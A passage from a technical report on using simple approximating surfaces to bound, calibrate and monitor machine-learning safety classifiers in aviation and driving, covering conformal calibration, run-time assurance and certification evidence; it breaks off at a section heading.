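An approximation can be wrong about the real system only if it disagrees with the classifier or the classifier is wrong. If t is the true label, this means

P(h ≠ t) ≤ P(h ≠ c) + P(c ≠ t).

With 5% disagreement and a classifier that is wrong on 2% of inputs, the approximation is wrong on at most 7%.

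The actual figure may be lower, because the approximation can be right where the classifier is wrong. For example, one mislabelled landing in the training data may distort the classifier's boundary locally, and a straight line will not reproduce the distortion. With only two labels, an approximation that disagrees with a wrong classifier must be right. In 10,000 inputs, a 5% disagreement rate means 500 disagreements, and a 2% classifier error rate means 200 errors. If none of these coincide, the approximation makes 700 errors. If all 200 classifier errors are among the disagreements, the approximation is right on those 200 and wrong on the other 300, or 3% of inputs.

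Even then, the approximation is less accurate than the classifier. To be more accurate, it would have to be right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that copies of regression networks could have high fidelity and still lose the network's accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the copies did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This supports Rudin's advice to train a simple model directly before relying on a copy.

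An error bound of 7% gives almost no information about safety when unsafe inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 landings are unsafe, a rule with 7% error could miss all of them. The engineer can apply the same reasoning to false-safe errors alone, measured as shares of all inputs. If the rule passes 10 landings that the classifier would stop, and the classifier passes 20 that end in an overrun, the rule passes at most 30 of the 100 unsafe landings.

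The approximation's error rate against the real system is at most the rate at which it disagrees with the classifier plus the classifier's own error rate, provided both rates are measured on the same distribution. If disagreement is measured on random queries and classifier error on recorded flights, their sum doesn't bound the approximation's error. With enough true labels, the engineer can compare the approximation with the real system directly. The bound is most useful when getting a true label requires a long simulation and a classifier query takes a millisecond.

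### What a clean test proves

Suppose an engineer fixes a surface and tests it on n independent unsafe cases, and it labels none of them safe. If its true false-safe rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is roughly 3/n.

| False-safe rate to rule out | Unsafe cases needed, with no errors |
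|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single error raises the 2,995 to about 4,740, and two errors raise it to about 6,290.

Only unsafe cases count toward these totals. If 1% of landings are unsafe, an engineer needs about 300,000 random landings to get 2,995 unsafe ones. The cases must also be independent, and 3,000 camera frames from one landing are closer to one case than to 3,000. The surface must also stay fixed. If the engineer repairs it after an error and reruns the same cases, finding no errors no longer supports the bound.

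Whether anyone can test for a rate of one in a billion depends on the reference. At a million queries per second, a classifier can process 3 billion inputs in 50 minutes. A simulator that takes three minutes per run, like the one in NASA's runway study, would need about 17,000 years for the same number. Ten thousand computers could finish in under two years, but the result would apply only to the simulator. By the combined bound, the simulator's own false-safe errors would also have to be rarer than one in a billion. Bensalem and colleagues consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for learned models because nobody has a full specification to check them against and the learning process is complex.

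Engineers can divide the target among several safeguards instead. Suppose dangerous conditions arise once in 1,000 flight hours, and a second safeguard fails one time in 1,000. The surface then needs a false-safe rate of only one in 1,000 to bring the total to 10^-9 per hour. 2,995 clean cases are enough to support that false-safe rate. This works only if the two safeguards fail independently. If they share an airspeed sensor, one fault could disable both.

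### Moving the surface to the cautious side

If a surface makes too many false-safe errors, the quickest remedy is to move it toward the safe side without changing its shape. For a plane with the safe side w·x ≤ b, replacing b with b − m‖w‖ moves it by a distance m. For a sphere around the safe class, reducing the radius has the same effect. Carlevaro and colleagues generalise this to any classifier whose score f(x) is negative for safe inputs by adding a constant ρ and requiring f(x) + ρ < 0. Each increase in ρ gives a safe region inside the previous one, so it never adds false-safe errors or removes false alarms.

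A shift is an inefficient way to fix a surface with the wrong shape. If a rule is 5 knots too lenient in one corner and accurate everywhere else, moving the whole surface by 5 knots removes the false-safe errors but adds false alarms along the rest of the boundary.

Under one definition of safety, however, a shift is exactly the right correction. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, accept an input only if its own chance of being safe is at least 1 − ε. By Bayes' rule, this is true when

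Γ(x) ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(ε/(1 − ε)).

Here p is the overall share of safe inputs, and Γ(x) is the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability density among unsafe inputs to its density among safe ones. The shape of the region depends only on Γ, while the accepted risk ε and p change only the threshold. Reducing ε from 50% to 5% lowers the threshold by 2.94. If p also drops from 50% to 10%, the threshold falls by another 2.20. The paper states the result for exponential families, which include the normal distribution, but the algebra works for any two positive densities.

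In practice, engineers have to estimate Γ from data. In a test with two normal distributions, the exact boundary was a hyperbola and the aim was to keep the false-safe rate below 5%. The measured rate was 0% for a straight line, 0.2% for a quadratic surface, and 0.9% for both a cubic surface and the exact region. The line's 0% rate isn't evidence of a good fit, since a surface that rejects nearly everything would also have a rate of 0%.

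### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses data to decide how far to move the surface. It comes from conformal prediction, a theory that Vladimir Vovk developed in the late 1990s. The engineer needs n labelled examples that played no part in the fit, and a score that is high when a label suits an input badly. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the score of each example with its true label.
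2. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The remaining labels include the true one with probability at least 1 − ε. If both "safe" and "unsafe" remain, the result is inconclusive, and a cautious system should treat the input as unsafe.

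The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples and the new input doesn't change their joint probability. This is a weaker assumption than independence. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, and the quantile rule follows from that.

To limit how often unsafe cases are judged safe, the engineer can calibrate on unsafe examples alone. Suppose a monitor limits airspeed plus tailwind, and the engineer has records of 99 unsafe landings. With ε = 5%, the calibration rule above sets the limit at the fifth-lowest sum. If the five lowest sums are 148, 149, 151, 152 and 153 knots, a landing counts as safe only below 153 knots. A new unsafe landing has a 5% chance of falling below that limit. For ε = 0.1%, the engineer would need at least 999 unsafe landings. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a robot controller's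 safety classifier on held-out unsafe examples, and *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same idea to cap a monitor's miss rate.

Calibrating on both classes together controls only the overall error. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect on 10,000 examples of the DNS-tunnelling traffic described earlier. The overall error stayed below ε for all three kinds of classifier. For logistic regression, the error within each class rose nearly in line with ε. For support vector data description, the errors in the two classes moved further apart as ε grew, and the method missed attacks at a higher rate than its average error rate.

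The 5% in the landing example is also an average over all the sets of 99 landings the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set will make the limit too high, and there is a 5% chance that the true false-safe rate exceeds 9%.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Landings from a dry summer don't support a guarantee for an icy winter, no matter how many the engineer has. A warning system can also break the assumption if it works, because pilots who avoid the flagged conditions change the mix of landings.

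### Probabilistic safety regions

The probabilistic safety regions of Carlevaro and colleagues add a confidence level that applies to the particular calibration set. The formula given earlier, with 2,238 examples for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, is a convenient shortcut. The exact condition is

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n, and r − 1 is the number of unsafe examples that may remain on the safe side. With 2,238 examples, the exact condition allows 14, while the shortcut allows 11.

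For r = 1, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the clean-test formula. The engineer would then need only 299 examples, but the most extreme unsafe example would determine the surface, so the result would be as sensitive to a wrong label as a fit with hard limits. A larger r requires more data but reduces that sensitivity.

The guarantee limits false-safe errors only as a share of all inputs, so it can offer little protection when unsafe inputs are rare. If the calibration set has fewer than r unsafe examples, the theorem allows the region to cover the whole domain. Suppose 0.2% of landings are unsafe and an engineer asks for ε = 1%. The 2,238 examples will include only four or five unsafe ones, so the engineer will probably get a valid guarantee for a rule that never gives a warning. Choosing ε far below the share of unsafe inputs, or calibrating on unsafe examples alone, avoids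 this problem.

Trying several surfaces also takes more data. If an engineer calibrates m candidate surfaces on the same examples and keeps the best, the chance that the guarantee fails can be up to m times as large. With 27 candidates, keeping that chance to at most 5% raises the number of examples the shortcut needs from 2,238 to about 4,700.

Carlevaro and colleagues tested the regions on simulated platoons, in which vehicles follow each other closely and the leader brakes. They used three kinds of classifier with nine settings each, and limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. With the 1% limit, the number of collision-free calibration examples inside the region ranged from 825 to 5,378, so the choice of classifier greatly affected how useful the region was.

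The collision rates are harder to reconcile with the theory, because 28 of the 81 reported rates exceeded the limit, including one of 16% for a limit of 10%. The calibration sets were large enough that any one region should have exceeded its limit only about once in a million tries. One possible explanation is that the results count collisions as a share of accepted inputs, whereas the theorem limits them as a share of all inputs. Anyone adopting the method should check which share a reported rate uses.

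A later test shows what shifting the boundary can achieve and how an engineer can lose the benefit. In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 runs in which 20 small robots crossed paths. They described each run by how evenly the robots spread out, and trained a classifier to separate runs with and without collisions. They then set ε to 10%, moved the boundary with each method, and approximated each resulting region with two simple threshold rules.

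| | Collision runs labelled safe | Collision-free runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Probabilistic safety region | 11.9% | 25.7% |
| Simple rules for that region | 9% | 31% |
| Conformal calibration | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| Simple rules for that region | 26% | 0% |

In the conformal case, the simple rules passed more collision runs than the original classifier did, so the simplification undid the whole correction. The guarantee covers only the calibrated surface, so it is better to simplify first and then calibrate the simple surface.

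### The largest disagreement with a trusted model

A low average error rate can still allow a gross error in a rare condition. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, write their measure of the worst disagreement between a model f and a trusted reference model f₀ as

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

D measures the difference between two outputs. It normally compares scores or probabilities, because labels can only be the same or different. C, the certification set, contains every input that the model might conceivably receive, regardless of how often it occurs, so it includes improbable ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

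Simple models make this maximum computable. A decision tree gives the same output throughout each leaf, so a program only has to compare pairs of leaves that overlap. For trees with 8 and 10 leaves, that is at most 80 comparisons. If both models are linear, their difference is also linear and is largest at a corner of the domain. With f = 2x1 − x2 and f₀ = x1 + x2 on the unit square, the difference is x1 − 2x2, which ranges from −2 at (0, 1) to 1 at (1, 0), so the maximum deviation is 2. The program can find the worst value of each variable separately, so the work is proportional to the number of variables. This also works for additive models, which add up one curve per variable.

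For a random forest, the program may run out of time and return only a lower and an upper bound. For a black box, it has to search by querying the classifier and may miss the worst case.

Wei and colleagues compared several models with eight-leaf reference trees. On census income data, the tree and an additive model disagreed most for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model's curve had an odd dip. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact. On mortgage data, the additive model favoured some applicants because they had asked for preapproval, even though their debt payments exceeded 52% of income. The tree rejected them, and an expert might well agree with the tree's decision.

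Another large disagreement favoured the newer, additive model. The tree gave every applicant in one group a 65% chance of approval, while the additive model gave lower chances to those with low incomes and high debts. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than a score to minimise.

The experiments also show that a test set isn't enough to find the maximum deviation. For the logistic and additive models, the deviation grew once the search could move away from the test examples. In some cases, making a model more complex kept raising the maximum deviation after accuracy had stopped improving. However, the result can be too pessimistic if the certification set includes impossible inputs.

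For a neural network f with a simple copy g, the combined error bound has a worst-case version:

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, g) + max D(g, f₀).

A program can compute the last term if g and f₀ are simple. The middle term is the copy's worst error anywhere in C, and in 2022 Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that could guarantee a bound on it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) calculates how many examples are enough for an extracted tree to reach a chosen fidelity with a chosen confidence, but that fidelity is an average over a distribution. If an engineer instead proves from the network's weights that it labels every point in a simple region safe, they can compare that region with the trusted model directly.

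## Using the approximation as a real-time monitor

While the system is in use, the classifier processes each input as usual, and a second program can compute which side of a calibrated surface the input lies on and how far it is from the surface. Based on the result, a fixed rule accepts the classifier's output, warns someone, or switches to a fallback, which is a simpler component or a safe action such as stopping.

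### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces it to the 2001 Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from a high-performance component to a verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes a version for uncrewed aircraft.

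He and colleagues modelled the architecture of their runway-tracking monitor on this standard. It has four parts:

- The complex function is the neural network.
- The monitor checks signals from the network and the aircraft, usually once or ten times a second. It can also use more trustworthy data, such as readings from a redundant sensor.
- The switch normally passes the network's estimate to the steering controller.
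- The fallback takes over when the monitor detects a violation. It may estimate the position from speed and heading, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires the monitor, switch and fallback to meet a higher level of assurance than the complex function. A simple surface makes this practical. The paper warns against treating the monitor as part of the complex function, because engineers would then have to assure both to the same level. That defeats the purpose if the level is low and costs more if it is high. The monitor must also keep working when the network fails. If the two share a processor, for example, a network that freezes could disable the monitor.

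The switch has to hand over control while the fallback can still recover. An aircraft one metre from the runway's edge and moving outward is still on the runway, but it may be too late for any fallback to keep it there. The handover surface should therefore lie inside the hazard boundary and enclose the conditions from which the fallback can still bring the system to safety. Engineers can locate that surface with the search methods described earlier if they start each simulation with the fallback in control.

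Brief errors also complicate monitoring. He and colleagues tolerate a heading estimate outside ±10 degrees if it lasts less than two seconds, because the steering controller corrects for short errors. A further rule can limit how often this happens, for example to three times in 20 seconds. Tolerating brief errors prevents false alarms but also delays genuine ones.

### Distance and time to crossing

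The signed distance to a plane, d = (b − w·x)/‖w‖, is positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side. If ẋ holds the rate of change of each variable, the input approaches the plane at the closing speed

v = w·ẋ/‖w‖.

If v is positive and stays constant, the input crosses the plane after

T = d/v = (b − w·x)/(w·ẋ).

The length ‖w‖ cancels, so T is in seconds whatever the units of the variables. The distance is harder to interpret if one variable is in metres and another in metres per second.

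Suppose a simple rule labels a taxiing aircraft safe while c + 4s ≤ 12, where c is its distance to the right of the centreline in metres and s is its sideways speed in metres per second. The aircraft is 4 metres out and drifting right at 1 metre per second, so c + 4s is 8. Its sideways speed is increasing by 0.25 metres per second every second, so c + 4s is rising by 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 per second. The estimated time to the limit is therefore T = (12 − 8)/2 = 2 seconds. Dividing the signed distance, 4/√17 or 0.97, by the closing speed, 2/√17 or 0.49, gives the same time. This estimate is slightly too long because the drift keeps growing. If the sideways acceleration stays constant, the aircraft reaches the limit after 1.8 seconds.

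Noise affects the closing speed more than the distance. If each reading of the left side can be off by 0.2, two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart could give any rate from −2 to 6 instead of the true 2. With readings one second apart, the rate lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and T between about 1.6 and 2.6 seconds. But this rate is an average over the past second, so it lags behind sudden changes.

Engineers then compare T with the time a response takes. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, waits two seconds to rule out a brief error, and relies on a fallback that needs one second to steer back, it has to start responding while T is still at least 3.1 seconds. In the example, T is 2 seconds, so it would already be too late. A suitable rule might accept the classifier's output while T is above 10 seconds, warn the operator between 10 and 3.1 seconds, and begin a handover below 3.1 seconds. The rule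 also needs a minimum distance, because a gust could push an aircraft across the surface even if it is flying parallel to it and has no crossing time.

### Telling a test pilot when to stop

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure how a new aircraft responds, so they can't know its behaviour exactly beforehand. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* describes a monitor that gives them a criterion for abandoning a manoeuvre. The test case was a simulated rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight became unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds earlier. It works in three steps:

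1. A linear formula takes the last three readings of six quantities, such as roll rate and sideways acceleration, and predicts their values 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. The monitor compares the prediction's distance to the nearest example from unsafe simulated flights with its distance to the nearest example from safe ones.
3. Conformal calibration converts the result into a risk value between 0 and 1. The pilot stops if this exceeds the miss rate that the test team has chosen to accept.

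The researchers trained the monitor on ten datasets with 50 unsafe flights each and tested it on 500 flights. The measured miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. But with only 50 unsafe flights, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms.

The monitor raised fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step, but it did no better than a simple limit on the predicted sideways acceleration. Because the prediction is linear, that limit amounts to two parallel planes in the space of the 18 recent readings, with the safe region between them. A very simple surface was enough for this task. The nearest-neighbour method is more useful when nobody can check the safety condition in flight, for example because it requires a lengthy analysis of structural loads.

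A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so a quarter-second warning leaves almost no time to move the controls. A real pilot would need an earlier warning, but predictions become less accurate the farther ahead they reach.

### Boxes around a network's internal activity

A monitor can also enclose the values of a network's hidden neurons instead of its inputs. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) does this to detect images from classes the network was not trained on. A classifier assigns every image to one of its training classes, often with high confidence even when the image belongs to none of them, so its confidence is a poor warning signal.

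To build the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues ran the training pictures through the network and recorded the outputs of neurons in layers near the end. For each class, they grouped the outputs for correctly classified pictures into clusters and drew the smallest possible box around each cluster. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, a minimum and a maximum. At run time, the monitor accepts the class the network predicts if the neurons' outputs fall inside one of the boxes for that class. Otherwise it reports "do not know".

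In Henzinger and colleagues' two-neuron example, one class has a box from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. An input that produces 0.02 and 0.40 would narrowly miss the box, although the network might be right. A warning this close to the edge suggests that the box is too tight, while a warning far outside any box suggests that the network is processing the input in a way that never occurred in training. On handwritten digits with five known classes, enlarging every box by 9% eliminated the false warnings. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training pictures per class, they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

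Checking the boxes took less than a millisecond per picture on a laptop. One test took 2 seconds with boxes and 121 seconds with more complicated shapes that also limited combinations of two neurons. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar pictures than those shapes did on one layer, and gave fewer false warnings. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists later monitors that use "resolution boxes" and others that combine boxes with Gaussian models.

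These boxes are simple to compute but hard to interpret. A box that bounds 40 neurons has 80 limits, and none of them corresponds to a speed or a distance that a pilot would recognise. The method also requires access to the network's internal values. An unfamiliar input that falls inside the right box triggers no warning.

### Fuzzy rules for driving conditions

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that predicts when a camera-based detector will miss an object. It uses conditions that people can recognise: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. Training on 6,127 driving images produced ten groups of similar conditions, each with a typical example and a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable.

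The rules are fuzzy, which means that an image can belong to a group to some degree. If r is its distance from the group's typical example and σ is the group's spread, its membership is

1/(1 + r²/σ²).

Membership is 50% at a distance of σ and 10% at 3σ, but never reaches zero. An engineer can easily read the typical example, but the group has no sharp edge to compare with a requirement.

The detector was likely to be unreliable on two groups of images: very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and certain images of city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the operating domain, then tested the monitor on new images from the remaining conditions. The table gives the results for hazardous misses, where the detector failed to detect a vehicle in the zone ahead of the car, with all figures as shares of the tested images.

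| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but it caught no hazardous misses. Its advantage was that it seldom interrupted the detector unnecessarily. They argue that excluding the worst conditions left little room for improvement. The roughly 2,300 images did contain only about 11 hazardous misses, so the monitor's true detection rate could still be as high as 24%. The table's first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor but don't, so small differences between rows mean little.

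The monitor did no better at finding missed objects in general. It caught about 4% of them, while random guesses caught about half but raised many more false alarms. The rules seem more useful for deciding where to collect training images than for stopping a car.

### A monitor without a simple surface

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach with SPROUT, which combines several measures of uncertainty. These include how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes and whether other classifiers agree with it. A second model, usually a random forest, uses these measures to accept or reject the prediction.

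A logistic regression classifier misclassified 22.6% of inputs from a network-intrusion dataset, and SPROUT caught every error by rejecting the same share of predictions. On photographs of food, it reduced one network's undetected errors from 16.7% to 3.3%. It helped much less on two other image datasets, and it made classification take four to five times as long.

One of its measures is close to a simple region. It sets a range for each input variable, 0.9 standard deviations either side of the average, and counts how many variables fall outside. In the version for classifiers trained on labelled tables, this measure had only 3% of the total importance, while measures based on agreement with other models had 87%. This suggests that limits on single variables add little when the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes. It is weak evidence against simple regions in general, because the ranges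 are so narrow that 37% of ordinary values fall outside them if a variable is normally distributed. A monitor for physical hazards also has a different task, and the relevant limits may be well known.

### Does anyone need to understand the boundary?

In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor's boundary doesn't have to be interpretable. They looked for conditions in which a simulated self-driving car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Their method, MLCSHE, makes up object detector outputs, such as the path of a pedestrian who isn't there, and feeds them to the rest of the car's software. Because the method doesn't test a particular detector, the resulting boundary should remain valid when engineers retrain or replace the detector.

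Each combination has 29 variables: seven describe the driving scenario, and 22 describe the paths of up to two detected objects. The search keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs, simulates pairs drawn from the two, and breeds new members from those whose pairs came closest to the boundary. Because some events in the simulator are random, Sharifi and colleagues define the boundary by probability. In their tests, the boundary is where 10% of nearby combinations are unsafe.

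Each combination's score is based on a 95% confidence interval for the share of its neighbours that are unsafe. The score is the distance from 10% to the farther end of that interval, divided by 0.9. If 2 of 20 simulated neighbours are unsafe, the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1% and the score is 0.22. If 20 of 200 are unsafe, the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9% and the score is 0.05. A combination therefore gets a low score only if it is close to the boundary and many of its neighbours have been simulated.

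Each search had a budget of about 1,300 simulations of around five minutes each. Over ten repeats, MLCSHE found an average of 57.5 clearly different combinations with scores below 0.1, compared with 18.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 0.5 for random search. With a stricter limit of 0.03, MLCSHE found none and the genetic algorithm found a few. No method achieved a score below 0.01, which would take more than 4,000 simulations in a single neighbourhood.

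Sharifi and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to explain why some combinations lead to violations and others don't, but they argue that the violations are real whether or not engineers can interpret them. This position is reasonable when the response is automatic, because automatic braking doesn't depend on anyone understanding the boundary.

However, people have to decide whether to trust the monitor before they install it. A reviewer can't tell from 58 points in 29 dimensions what the monitor will do between them, but anyone who compares the NASA runway tracker's operating hours with its test results can see that 2:30 p.m. is too late. In many systems people also have to act on the alarm, and a pilot who doesn't know the reason for it may hesitate or choose the wrong response. The violations have also been shown only in simulation. Sharifi and colleagues counted boundary points but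 didn't build a monitor from them, so their experiments don't show how well one would work. An uninterpretable boundary may be acceptable for automatic braking, but only after the finished monitor has been tested extensively on new cases.

### Readable rules from airport records

Engineers can also get readable rules without copying a classifier. In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) learned such rules from incident reports and records of routine airport traffic. A language model extracts facts from the reports, and a vision-language model extracts them from airport images overlaid with aircraft tracks. Experts fix the vocabulary in advance, with terms such as "landing on this runway" and "crossing this runway". A logic program then searches for rules that cover every unsafe example and no safe one, and discards extracted facts it can't reconcile with the rest.

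From 300 incident reports, the system produced 15 rules. One of them flags a possible collision when one aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing. The test used 28 real runway incursions and 10 constructed ones. The rules caught 39 of 44 unsafe examples and raised no false alarms on 44 safe ones, for an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules written directly by a language model scored 70.4%, and rules from a single run of the logic program without the consistency checks scored 50.8%. When the system had only ten reports, its rules caught 16 of the 44 unsafe examples.

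Wang and colleagues prepared the facts for the test scenarios by hand, so these scores don't reflect mistakes that software might make when interpreting live traffic. The rules also describe a single moment, so they can't account for the fact that a crossing aircraft will be clear of the runway long before the other one lands. According to the CMU Robotics Institute, the intended solution is to apply the rules to the paths that a separate collision-prediction system forecasts.

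World2Rules derives its rules from real events, so it doesn't inherit the mistakes of an existing classifier. It can still miss dangers that are rare or that the reports omit. Its last step drops any rule that covers less than a fifth as many unsafe examples as the best-supported rule, which could remove a correct rule about a rare type of collision.

### How monitors fail, and how it shows in the logs

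To find a monitor's failures, engineers need a log of the whole period of use, including the times without alarms. It should contain the inputs, the labels from the classifier and the monitor, the signed distance, any handover or human response, and the outcome. After a handover, a safe landing could mean either that the alarm was false or that the handover prevented an accident. Engineers can investigate by replaying the flight in a simulator with the classifier still in control.

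**Inputs outside the operating domain.** An untested input far out on the safe side of a plane has a large margin, so it looks especially safe. In the log, some of these inputs have values beyond the domain's limits. Others have every value within its limits but in a new combination, which shows up as an unusually large distance to the nearest tested case. The monitor should therefore check that an input is within the domain before evaluating the surface, and warn or hand over if it is not.

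**Drift after deployment.** If pilots gradually start to land faster, signed distances shrink from month to month and alarms become more frequent. Suppose a monitor normally raises 5 alarms per 1,000 landings. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in only about one of every 4,400 such batches, so engineers who see that many should look for a cause. Other changes don't affect the logged inputs. As tyres wear, for example, an aircraft needs more runway to stop from the same speed, so less runway is left after each landing even though the signed distances look normal. The classifier's own uncertainty can't replace these checks. *GURU* cites earlier research showing that uncertainty estimates become less reliable as the data change.

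A monitor can share the classifier's mistakes if it copies the classifier's labels, learns from the same data or relies on the same sensor. The log then shows no disagreement, which engineers could mistake for evidence of safety. They can discover the shared mistake only through an accident, a near miss or an independent sensor. If the classifier and the monitor each miss 1% of dangerous inputs independently, they should both miss the same input about once in 10,000. Twenty joint misses in 10,000 dangerous inputs would point to a common cause. According to *GURU*, the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. For a classifier's monitor, this could mean fitting the surface to simulations or flight records and giving the monitor a separate sensor.

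**Alarm fatigue.** People tend to ignore alarms that are usually false. Suppose one landing in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous landings but raises false alarms on 1% of the others. In a million landings, it would give 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Engineers could detect alarm fatigue by checking the log for crews responding more slowly over time, cancelling more alarms without acting, or switching the monitor off. To make half the alarms genuine at the same detection rate, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. A surface that fits the hazard boundary better can help. Moving the surface outward also reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more dangerous landings.

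## Using the approximation as certification evidence

Developers must convince an authority that safety-related software, including a monitor, meets its requirements before it can be used in flight. The usual way of doing this doesn't work for a learned classifier.

### Why the usual evidence stops at the weights

Avionics engineers derive requirements for each system from what the aircraft must do, then derive software requirements from those, and finally write the code. For example, a requirement to prevent overruns might lead to a software requirement to warn the crew if fewer than 100 metres of runway will remain, which a single comparison in the code then implements. An examiner can follow this chain in both directions to find unimplemented requirements and code that doesn't trace back to any requirement.

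Training breaks the chain because nobody can trace a network's weights back to specific requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same point in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and also expects failure analysis to be difficult. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail, but they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

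Standard software testing also loses much of its value. Testers usually check that their tests have run every part of the code. A network's code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so a handful of inputs can run all of it, whatever the weights are. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data determine what a learned component does, rather than instructions as in conventional software.

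A simple surface can restore part of the chain. The rule for a taxiing aircraft in the previous section was c + 4s ≤ 12, where c is the distance to the right of the centreline in metres and s is the sideways speed in metres per second. Since 4s is how far the aircraft drifts in four seconds at a steady speed, the rule means that it must still be within 12 metres of the centreline four seconds from now. An engineer can state this as a requirement, then justify the four seconds by the time the fallback needs and the 12 metres by the width of the pavement. If the fit had returned 3.7 and 11.4, the engineer could round them to 4 and 11, which gives a slightly stricter rule for an aircraft drifting right.

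### Three claims for the same surface

A manufacturer could submit such a surface to support any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Reference for errors | Main evidence | What happens to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surface explains the classifier | The classifier | Fidelity across the operating domain, largest disagreement, stable coefficients, tests with users | It still needs full assurance of its own |
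| The surface is a certified monitor around an uncertified classifier | The real system | False-safe rate, early enough handover, independent inputs, a reliable fallback | It may need less assurance |
| The surface replaces the classifier | The real system | False-safe and false-alarm rates, plus the usual evidence for conventional software | It stays on the ground |

**Explanation.** Claiming that the approximation explains the classifier does the least for safety, because a classifier can be perfectly explained and still be dangerous. The explanation can still help an examiner decide what to test, as the extracted diabetes tree helped a physician notice a strange pattern. The evidence also goes out of date easily. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, stress that performance guarantees must still hold after the network moves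 from the development computer to the aircraft. If engineers compress a network to fit the flight hardware, its boundary may move, and they have to measure again how closely the approximation matches it.

Under run-time assurance, the safety claim rests mostly on the approximating surface and the fallback. The uncertified classifier must still be examined, because the authority certifies the aircraft with the classifier in it. The manufacturer must at least show that a classifier failure can't disable the monitor and that handovers aren't frequent enough to become a hazard themselves.

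If the surface replaces the classifier, the classifier is only a design tool that helped engineers draw the surface, and how closely the two match no longer matters. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified. Engineers could therefore argue that the classifier needs no approval, but only if they test the surface against the real system instead of trusting the classifier's labels.

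Replacement works only when a simple model is accurate enough, which is more likely with a few measured quantities than with camera images.

### What the authorities ask for

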